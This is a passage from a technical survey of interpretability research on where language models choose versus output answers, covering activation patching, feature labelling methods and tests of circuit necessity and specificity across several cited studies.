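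With the scaling factor fixed, every component adds directly to the logits. A component in layer 5 can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The last MLP block has no later layers to act through, so it can affect the answer only by raising some tokens' logits relative to others. The same is nearly true of the layers just before it.

We should expect the last layers to contain features that promote output tokens whether the model selects its answer at layer 10 or layer 25, so finding them is weak evidence for either. These features also stand out in attribution graphs because pruning favours features that strongly influence the output.

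Late layers can also appear to choose an answer when they only sharpen the probabilities. If two candidates have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Doubling both logits changes this to 88% and 12%, but the same candidate remains the more likely one. Lieberum and colleagues found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They suspect that late components do the reverse of sharpening and weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't test this explanation.

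### Moving the options

Researchers can separate the choice of an answer from its output with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two prompts have to differ so that the answer's content, its position in the list and its letter each predict a different output.

For example, suppose the receiving prompt is the one about corn, where the correct answer is A. The other prompt is about elephants and lists (Q) blue, (Z) yellow, (R) grey and (X) pink, so its correct answer is R. One copies the state at the final token from the elephant run into the corn run, at one layer at a time:

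| Answer to the corn prompt after patching | What the copied state seems to carry |
|---|---|
| A | nothing yet that determines the answer |
| B | the content, since grey is option B here |
| C | the position, since grey was third in the other list |
| R | the letter itself |

If the answer changes from B or C to R as the patch moves deeper, the model chose before it found the letter.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses prompts of this kind, in which both the position and the letters change. It hypothesizes that a model first computes a pointer to the correct option and then uses it to fetch the letter. Its results are consistent with that order.

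*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* uses a version of the test with two prompts. The first lists two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeats the first entity. The second lists the same pairs in the opposite order but ends with the same entity, so the correct attribute is the same in both. If patching makes the model give the wrong attribute, the patch must have transferred the position. This effect was concentrated in two heads of the network's first layer, while the effect of fetching the attribute was spread over several later layers.

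### From Chinchilla to Olmo

Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on a benchmark of exam questions. They had good reason to treat binding an answer to its letter as a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but only 26% when it had to give a letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On artificial questions that asked only which option matched a given word, the smaller models answered with a letter but did not reliably choose the correct one.

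The study found two main groups of heads in the large model. "Content gatherers", mostly in layers 19 to 26, attend from the final token to the text of the correct option. "Correct letter" heads, the strongest of which is in layer 40, attend to the correct letter and raise its logit. One content gatherer in layer 24 had little direct effect on the output but a large total effect, because it influenced where the correct letter heads attended.

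The order of the text suggests that the letter heads depend on an earlier choice. In "(B) grey", the letter comes before the word, so the activation at "B" can't contain anything about grey, and the heads must get at least some information about the correct option from elsewhere. But a letter's activation can carry information about whether a preceding option was correct, so Lieberum and colleagues couldn't rule out that these heads also do some of the choosing.

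The content gatherers are about a quarter to a third of the way through the model, and the strongest letter head is at the midpoint, which doesn't fit the idea that the model chooses its answer in the last layers. Some components that promote letters also don't track the right answer. "Single letter" heads, for instance, mostly attend to one fixed letter and seem to behave the same way whichever option is correct.

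The correct letter heads were only partly general. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the information the heads use to direct their attention into three dimensions, which seemed to encode "the nth item in a list". The compressed version worked as well as the full one for the letters A to D, but only partly for random letters. When the options were labelled with numbers instead of letters, the heads hardly contributed.

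Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, ran similar tests on smaller open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, they moved the correct option to another place in the list and patched the state at the final token. The patch began to change the answer decisively at layer 24, mainly because of a single attention head. But moving the option changes both its position and its letter, so this result can't separate the two.

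They then kept the position fixed and replaced A to D with the numbers 1 to 4. This time layer 29 was critical. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the symbol. The result was similar when the labels were the random letters Q, Z, R and X. The model's intermediate predictions gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't options in the prompt, then switched to the right labels at layer 29. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made the same switch at layer 23 of 28.

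Olmo's layer 24 mattered both for a benchmark of commonsense completions and for a task like the corn question, where the prompt gives the answer away. The simplest explanation is that layer 24 brings the result to the final token rather than choosing it, and that Olmo evaluates harder options elsewhere.

Attention heads also did most of the selection between answer letters in Olmo. In the late layers, the MLP blocks raised the logits of all the answer letters about equally, while the attention heads raised the correct letter's logit more than the others. An attribution graph of such a model could therefore include many late features that promote letters without showing how the model selects one, as happened with the World War II question.

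### Choosing before the answer line

Patching only the final token can miss a choice that the model makes earlier in the text. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, therefore looked at the tokens between and after the options. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), using school science questions.

A probe could identify the winning option in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens of the answer line. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and reused the probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the output, they identified only the new letter.

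To check whether the model uses these signals, they copied them from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, in which the correct answer had a different letter. They measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer's logit. Copying the winner signal at the final line break scored close to 0. At the last token before the answer, the score rose above 1. Although a probe can read the winner at the line break, there is no evidence that this signal controls the answer.

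Another experiment by Wong and colleagues is better evidence for an early choice. They used a different probe to detect, after each option, whether that option is correct, and copied only this signal between prompts. Faithfulness was 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen when they matched options by letter, but near zero or negative when they matched them by text. They conclude that the signal is tied to the letter.

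The design would probably produce this difference anyway. The same text is correct in both prompts, so matching by text copies "correct" onto an option that already has it, while matching by letter copies it onto a wrong option. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about letters, but it shows that changing the model's evaluation of an option at the end of that option's text can change the final answer.

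### Inference and verbalisation

A model can also choose an answer and produce the output in separate steps when the prompt doesn't list options. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave models a few solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. Some prompts used the labels "true" and "false", while others replaced them with arbitrary words, such as "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". Tao and colleagues propose that the model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then verbalises it in the words the prompt requires.

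They tested this by copying the state at the last token from a run that would answer "true" into a run that would answer "dog". If the copied state carries an answer that isn't yet tied to a word, the second run should produce "cat", which neither run would have given by itself. In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, the result depended on the layer:

| Layers patched | Usual output | Interpretation |
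|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog" | the copied state doesn't yet determine the answer |
| 18–20 | "cat" | the answer is there, but not its word |
| 21–27 | increasingly "true" | the state already carries the original word |

In layers 18 to 20, nearly all the label pairs produced the predicted switch at least 70% of the time. All four models tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed the pattern at similar layers across several datasets. The results exclude each model's last layer, because replacing the state there amounts to replacing the output token.

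Tao and colleagues tested whether the copied state contained a result or only a description of the new case, which the receiving run then classified. They gave the two runs different tasks, so that only the first run's task led to the predicted answer. With one exception, the patches still produced that answer more often than chance. This suggests that the state contained a result, though the effect was less consistent than with the label words.

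This evidence suggests that Gemma-7B reaches its answer about two-thirds of the way through its layers and uses most of the remaining layers to put it into words. This is late enough to support a loose version of the staged reading. But it would also mean that the features in the last quarter of the model, which look most like answer selection, are mainly part of verbalisation. The tasks were also all classifications, where the small set of labels makes it unusually easy to separate choosing an answer from verbalising it.

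### Heads that retrieve, process and decide

*A Implies B* (2024) traces a longer chain of reasoning. A typical problem gives two rules ("A or B implies C", "D implies E") and three facts ("A is true", "B is false", "D is true"), and the model has to begin a short proof of the truth value of C. The correct first word is "A", because A is the true fact that makes C true.

In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

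1. Rule-locating heads, such as one in layer 19, attend from the queried variable to the rule that concludes it.
2. Mover heads, such as one in layer 23, carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads, such as one in layer 26, attend to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads, such as one in layer 30, attend to the variable the model should write.

To test whether these heads are sufficient, the researchers froze all the other heads at their values from a prompt with a different question. The 13 heads in the circuit preserved 94% of the model's usual logit difference between the two candidate answers. When the researchers removed any one group, the figure fell to 17% or to below zero, meaning the model preferred the wrong candidate. They also swapped the order of the rules and changed the facts, and the heads with the matching roles responded most strongly.

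The decision heads may only find the token that names an answer already chosen by the fact-processing heads, which put about 60% of their attention on the sentence with the right fact. Removing either group ruins the answer, so this test doesn't show which group makes the choice and which only outputs it. Patching the decision heads between prompts with different variable names could show whether the patch transfers the variable itself or only its place among the facts. In Gemma-2-27B, several fact-processing heads affect the output directly, so this larger model seems to rely less on a separate last step.

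The decision heads in the logic circuit are about 70% of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which supports the idea that the model selects its answer fairly late. Geva and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall, where attention extracts the right attribute mostly in the upper layers. But attention heads make the selection in both cases, and MLP blocks play only a limited role in the logic circuit, so transcoder features would show little of this process.

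The order of the prompt also affects when the model can choose an answer. The three models in *A Implies B* did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, which came last. In the multiple-choice prompts, the question comes before the options, so the model can judge each option as it reads it. Small three-layer networks that the researchers trained on the logic problem behaved differently, and part of the answer was already readable after the second layer.

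### Answers that exist before they are due

Sometimes a model represents a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole second line. The features that finally promote "rabbit" therefore implement a choice the model made many tokens earlier.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for calling this planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, not just as the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", which might cause it to write "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, because the model can predict "is" without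 representing "Austin".

The simplest test asks the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to get the article right. Success depended on size within the Qwen-3 family:

| Parameters | Choice of article | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | always "a" | seldom active |
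| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes "an" where needed | far fewer active when the model gets "an" wrong |
| 14 billion | "an" in over 80% of the cases that need it | many active, even when it fails |

Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in the cases the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in the cases they had got wrong, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on the probability of "a", the more common article, which models can produce by default. When the researchers froze all the other features, the effects became much weaker, so the planned word seems to influence the choice of article partly through intermediate features that promote it.

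Couplets were harder for the models. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for another sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. This is forward planning, but the rewritten lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. The larger models showed some signs of planning short phrases, such as "in the night", but little planning of a whole line.

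These experiments show at which token the model chooses an answer, but not at which layer. A feature for "accountant" at the word "is" could be in a late layer, so evidence of planning doesn't show that the choice happens in early layers. But researchers who study only the final token can mistake the point where the model writes an answer for the point where it chooses one. To find the layer where the choice happens, they also need to patch every layer at the earlier tokens, starting with the first one where the answer could be known.

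## Whether a feature's label tells its role

Studies of shared features mostly infer what each layer does from the labels of its features, rather than measuring it with patching or ablation. Their account of the stages therefore can't be more reliable than the labels.

### Writing and scoring a label

To write a label, researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active, mark the active tokens, and ask a second language model what the marked tokens have in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score its answer:

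- Simulation: a model reads the label and predicts how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation with the real activity.
- Detection: a model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: a model sees texts with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether these are the tokens that activate the feature.

All three scores measure whether the label predicts where the feature is active. The label "the word 'is'" could get a perfect score whether the feature raises the probability of the right answer, lowers it or has no effect.

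Some researchers also apply the model's output step directly to a feature's decoder vector to see which tokens the feature promotes. This gives evidence about the feature's effects, but misses those that occur through later layers or at later positions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this problem locality bias in *ADAG*, and argue that example texts have it too. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. On the output side, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

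Locality bias could therefore make early layers look more syntactic than they are. An early neuron tends to respond to nearby words, so it is easy to give it a precise label about a word or phrase, but much of its effect may come later in the text, and the label doesn't describe that effect. These measurements were made on neurons, so they may not apply equally to transcoder features.

### A feature that looks like a detector of "is"

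Birardi and Paulo give an example of how a single prompt can mislead. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one layer-20 feature is weakly active only on the final "is", so it looks like a detector of "is". When they measured it on five more prompts, it showed no visible activity on the "is" in "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", but it was active on "the" and "as" elsewhere. It was most active on the "the" just before "capital city", at about 63, compared with 3.6 on the original prompt. They conclude that it promotes the word "capital".

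This explanation is much better than "detects 'is'", but the feature's activity alone can't confirm it. The feature was also fairly active on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", so it might promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital". To find out, one would have to check which tokens the feature makes more likely, or ablate it.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo turned this comparison into an automatic method, probe prompting. For each attribution graph, a language model extracts the main concepts and writes four or five short prompts, called probes, about them, with wording similar to the original prompt. The method records how active each feature is on every token of the probes and summarises the results in a signature. This includes how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether those are function words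 (such as "is" and "the") or content words.

Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. The method tries them in this order and applies the first one that fits:

| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary: detects one word | peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, with only one distinct peak |
| Say-X: promotes a word | peaks much higher on function words than on content words, with confidence of at least 0.9, and is in layer 7 or later |
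| Relationship: responds to a relation or context | activity is spread out over the text |
| Semantic concept: responds to related words | is in layer 3 or earlier, or doesn't peak clearly on function words |
| Review (excluded) | fits none of the above |

To name a Say-X feature, the method looks for a content word within seven tokens of the function word. It groups features that have the same role and name. For the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)".

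The rules assign roles using only a feature's activity and depth, so a "Say-X" feature may not make the model more likely to say X. The rules could easily assign "Say (Austin)" to the feature that Lindsey and colleagues found just before "Austin", even though that feature lowers the probability of "Austin". When Birardi and Paulo changed the thresholds by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed roles, so the roles are fairly stable. However, several clustering methods selected between eight and 13 groups rather than four, so the four roles are a coarse division.

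### Swapping one entity for another

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer a question about one entity as if it were about another. For a question about Fort Wayne, they suppressed features for Indiana and Indianapolis and amplified those for Minnesota and Saint Paul, and the model switched its answer to Saint Paul. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's short continuation.

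They compared the labelled groups with two controls. One was a random set of features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer. The other was made up of the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled set. The table gives the share of successful swaps:

| Domain | Labelled groups | Random, same layers | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|
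| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A pair of states counts as a success in the 72.8% figure if any of several attempts worked. The researchers could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, which gives seven options. They also searched for a better strength. With all three sets at the default strength, 31.4% of swaps worked. The best single combination, state and capital, reached 43.6%. The researchers also tried the random control at several strengths and with three different sets, but not with the seven combinations.

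Even without the extra attempts, the labelled groups did better than the random sets. Birardi and Paulo give the random sets' success rate at the default strength as 4.6% in one place and 0.2% in another. The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table, since the best of three random sets can't do worse than their average. But both reported rates are far below the labelled groups' 31.4%.

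A smaller experiment is better evidence that the labels matter. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states in their dataset to Austin, using different sets of features for Texas. Their own groups of features worked for 40 states and groups chosen by a person worked for 38, while the 100 most influential features worked for only six. When they shuffled the labels on the person's 22 features and repeated the same search over combinations and strengths, no swap worked. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the result, although the experiment covers only one target.

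The choice of features mattered even more for Books. Only 6.7% of swaps worked at the default setting, but 66.7% worked when the researchers left out the features for the character named in the question. Paintings did badly partly because its answers are first names, such as "Claude", which have many associations besides painters. It also had the most error nodes. The researchers compared the labelled groups with the most influential features on 56 pairs of paintings, and the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the conference version, claims in its abstract that the labelled groups steer as predicted in all four domains, which overstates the evidence for Paintings.

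Successful swaps show that the groups contain information about particular entities. They don't test the four roles separately, because the features for a capital can include some that supposedly detect its name and others that supposedly promote it. Some failures also suggest that a label was wrong or too broad. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified features for the company and expected the founder's name, Palmer, but the model's top prediction was "Rift", a product name. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model's output was Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital.

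Removing the original answer was much easier than producing the new one. At the default setting, random sets removed it in 83.4% of cases for US states, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups. In the other three domains, random sets removed it more often. Losing the correct answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, because suppressing unrelated features often has the same result.

### When depth is part of the label

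The rule that Say-X features must be in layer 7 or later guarantees that probe prompting finds none before layer 7. Suppose a feature is active only on a few function words, each just before an important content word. The role it gets depends on its layer:

- In layers 0–3, it gets a semantic role, because the fourth rule accepts any feature this early.
- In layers 4–6, it fits none of the rules, so the method excludes it.
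- In layers 7–25, it becomes a Say-X feature.

Birardi and Paulo call the layer conditions a rough prior, based on what they had observed in Gemma-2-2B. The prior may well be right, since late layers have fewer ways to affect the answer other than by promoting tokens. But results that depend on this prior can't confirm it. The layer conditions also affect their scaffold measure, because the name of a feature before layer 7 can't change from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)".

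The rule only partly determines the depth of Say-X features. Its cutoff, layer 7, is only about a quarter of the way through the model, so it would be a real finding if most of these features were after layer 16. To test the prior behind the cutoff, one could drop the layer condition and count how many features in layers 0–6 meet the other conditions.

A similar assumption affects ELIA, a web tool that explains a model's circuits to non-experts. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) used it on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A second model labels each feature from the tokens that activate it most and writes a summary of what the layers do. The tool then splits the summary into claims. It checks numbers directly against the data, but the same second model judges whether the more abstract claims are plausible.

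In the published example, the model completes "The capital of France is". The checker marks as verified the claim that early layers recognise basic syntax, partly because this is "a well-established general principle". It uses similar principles to approve claims that middle layers develop abstract meaning and late layers combine the information.

The labels in the example fit these principles poorly. A feature labelled "country capitals" is in layer 4, and several labelled "article structures" are highly active in layer 21, which ELIA calls a middle layer. Features labelled "country-related phrases" are in layers 8, 19 and 20. From the labels alone, one could just as easily conclude that the model recognises the subject early and handles grammar later.

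Eidt and Feldhus report that 96–98% of the claims about circuits passed these checks. Since the checker accepts general principles as evidence, a high score doesn't show that the data support the stages. Eidt and Feldhus also found that ablating the features and paths ELIA identified changed the output much more than ablating random ones. This is evidence that the features matter, but not that the layers have the roles ELIA gives them.

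### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

Features can get good labels even when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model then labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder.

The random models often had fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained ones, especially among the larger models. In a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. This suggests that the labels in the random models describe real patterns in the text. A random network still gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word even though the network does nothing useful with it.

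A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues used the same kind of entropy as Harrasse and colleagues, but calculated it over the tokens in each feature's most activating texts instead of over languages, so a feature active on only one token scores zero. Average entropy increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This is evidence that training makes deeper features less tied to particular words, and it doesn't depend on labels. But entropy measures only a feature's input, and the control had high entropy too, so high entropy alone doesn't mean that a feature is abstract.

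Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the dictionary partly random. In some versions, they fixed the encoder or decoder vectors at random values. In another, they let the decoder vectors move only slightly from their random starting points. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

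This result means that a good label, or even a successful edit, is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. It doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because the researchers still trained the rest of each dictionary.

They also tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. This could bias studies of shared features, because common features are the most likely to recur across prompts. The features that best represent a particular category may be missing from the dictionary.

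### Annotating whole graphs

Two systems from 2026 label and group the features of an entire attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions without seeing the features' layers or positions.

The researchers compared these groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. The table shows their results when the system could use the 100 most influential features, which gives groups of roughly the same size as the human ones:

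| Test | Human groups | Automatic groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the feature that belongs to the group, out of ten | 66.6% | 83.1% | 22.1% |
| Find the five texts that activate the group, out of ten | 81.8% | 82.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours groups whose descriptions use similar words, since a model matches one description to another. Neither test measures what the features do. The results on 100 questions about capitals are more relevant. The system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Removing the group's contribution lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to reveal structure that earlier research had found.

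ADAG goes further in describing effects. It groups MLP neurons rather than transcoder features, and uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. For a neuron with activity $m$, an input token $x^{(i)}$ and the logit $y_j$ of a possible answer, the two quantities are

$$\text{input}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

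The output score has a sign, so ADAG can separate neurons that support an answer from ones that oppose it, even if the same words activate both. A model writes separate descriptions of the inputs and outputs. Another model predicts the scores from each description, and the correlation between predicted and real scores measures how accurate the description is.

Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions with automatic ones for eight groups that people had put together from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For inputs, the expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the automatic ones. For outputs, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. They had an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of 20 for each group. Still, the expert's lower score on outputs suggests that people also find it harder to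 describe effects than inputs.

They then ran ADAG from start to finish and set each group's activity to zero. Most groups had little effect on their own, but a few behaved as their labels suggested. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". Without a group labelled as opposing southern capitals, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%. A label based only on example texts could easily have left out that this second group makes "Austin" less likely.

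### Labelling features without their layers

These systems make a fairer test of the three stages possible. Researchers would label the features first, without any information about depth, and only then check where each type of feature is:

1. Define "syntax", "domain knowledge" and "answer selection" before looking at any features, without mentioning layers. Include an option for features that fit none of them.
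2. Give the annotator each feature's activity on varied probes and its measured effects on the output, including their sign. Leave out its layer, index and position in the graph.
3. Have several people or models assign the types independently, and check how often they agree.
4. Reveal the layers and test whether the types differ in depth by more than chance.

For the last step, suppose the "syntax" features have an average layer of 6 and the "domain knowledge" features an average layer of 11. The researchers could shuffle the layer numbers among the features 10,000 times and count how often the gap between the two averages is at least five layers. If only 20 shuffles produced a gap that large, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With per-layer transcoders, they would first need to group features that repeat the same information at successive layers, or one piece of information could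 count as many independent examples.

The annotator should record a feature's inputs and effects separately, because they can lead to different labels. A feature that is active on "is" and promotes "capital" would count as syntax by its input and possibly as answer selection by its effect. If the three stages appeared only in the input labels, they would describe what activates features at each depth rather than what the layers do.

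A feature's effect is hardest to measure in the early layers, where features act mostly through later layers. If researchers looked only at the tokens a feature promotes directly, many early features would seem to have no clear effect, and the annotator might classify them as syntax by default. Researchers could reduce this problem by ablating each feature and measuring the change in the final output, though features that matter only in combination could still appear to do nothing.

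## Testing that a circuit is shared within a category and specific to it

A set of shared features may not be a circuit for its category, even if every feature is labelled correctly. The model's output might not depend on those features, might depend on different ones for half of the prompts, or might depend on the same ones for every task. To rule these possibilities out, researchers have to ablate the features, compare the effect with a control, and repeat the test on other categories.

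### Four criteria

Removing a large enough part of any network does some damage, so a test of necessity needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define it as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{circuit}}}{a_{\text{full}}}$$

where $a_{\text{circuit}}$ is the model's accuracy without the circuit, $a_{\text{control}}$ its accuracy without a control set, and $a_{\text{full}}$ its normal accuracy. If a model normally scores 80%, but scores 20% without the circuit and 72% without the control, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 20)/80 = 0.65.

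Their control is a random set of attention heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. It has as many of each as the circuit does, but they may come from different layers. Testing a claim about stages requires a stricter control, with the same number of units as the circuit in every layer. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer ruins a model's performance, while deleting a middle layer has little effect. A circuit with many units in early layers would therefore look necessary when compared with a control that has few there, regardless of what those units do.

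Sufficiency reverses the ablation. Researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else with average activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m$ is a score such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. The subscripts refer to keeping only the circuit, keeping nothing and keeping the whole model. A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B.

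They tested their circuits on new sentences but left out the first third of each circuit, because early components mostly process specific tokens and the new sentences contained different tokens. The test therefore gives no evidence about the early part of the circuit, where syntax is processed according to the staged reading. The omission also suggests that early features found with one vocabulary may not carry over to another.

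Consistency, the reuse fraction from the discussion of depth profiles, is the average share of a prompt's units that belong to the consensus set. We can conclude little from consistency alone, because the same units can evidently recur in a model that can't do the task. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through training and found that reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although the model stayed near chance on addition and multiple-choice questions for most of training.

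For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that category $A$ loses when researchers remove category $B$'s circuit. With $n$ categories, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

It is near zero if other categories' circuits damage $A$ as much as its own does.

### Two damage tables

Suppose a model scores 80% on both A and B. In one invented case, removing each circuit has these effects:

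| Removed | Points lost on A | Points lost on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 60 | 55 |
| B's circuit | 57 | 62 |
| Random set matched to A's circuit | 8 | 7 |

In another, the losses are:

| Removed | Points lost on A | Points lost on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 60 | 10 |
| B's circuit | 12 | 58 |
| Random set matched to A's circuit | 8 | 7 |

The necessity of A's circuit for A is 0.65 in both cases, so testing only A wouldn't distinguish them. But the specificity gap for A is 3 points in the first case and 48 in the second. In the first case, both categories probably depend on A's circuit. In the second, removing A's circuit harms B little more than removing random units does.

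The gap compares numbers within a column, which can mislead when the table isn't symmetrical. Suppose removing A's circuit lowers the score on A by 60 points and on B by 55, while removing B's circuit lowers the score on A by only 10 and on B by 60. The gap for A is 50 points, even though removing A's circuit hurts B almost as much as A. This could happen if A's circuit included many units that B needs and A doesn't. So one also has to compare the numbers within A's row, which differ by only 5 points. Averaged over all categories, the two comparisons give the same result, so the choice between them matters only for claims about a particular circuit.

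Accuracy also has limits that can create or hide a gap. If B consists of four-option questions on which the model scores 40%, and ablation reduces the model to guessing at 25%, B can lose only 15 points. A circuit that is equally important to both categories would then look specific to A. If an ablation is so strong that accuracy drops to zero in every category, even a specific circuit can show no gap.

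### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani ran these tests on five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, working out which of two people receives an object, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

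They paired every prompt with a corrupted version that had a different answer, such as the same question with its options reordered. They used two methods to estimate how much each unit contributes to the right answer. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, averaged over several points between the prompts. RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified gradient that holds attention patterns and normalisation constant, much as attribution graphs do.

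The units were either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. Neurons can produce compact circuits even though they are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

For each example, they kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of 1,000 examples, and they measured the damage on 200 others:

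| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Components recur across the examples of a task, but they aren't specific to it. Neurons are much more specific but rarely recur. Replacing units with average activations instead of setting them to zero showed the same contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

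The recurring neurons make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, yet removing them lowers accuracy far more than removing random neurons does. A set of shared units can therefore be very important to a category and still leave out most of what the model does on any one prompt.

Component reuse is high partly because the model has few components. Gemma-2-2B has 234, so a 10% circuit contains 24, and in every task at least 19 of the 24 that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the same ones are bound to recur in nearly every circuit, whatever the task.

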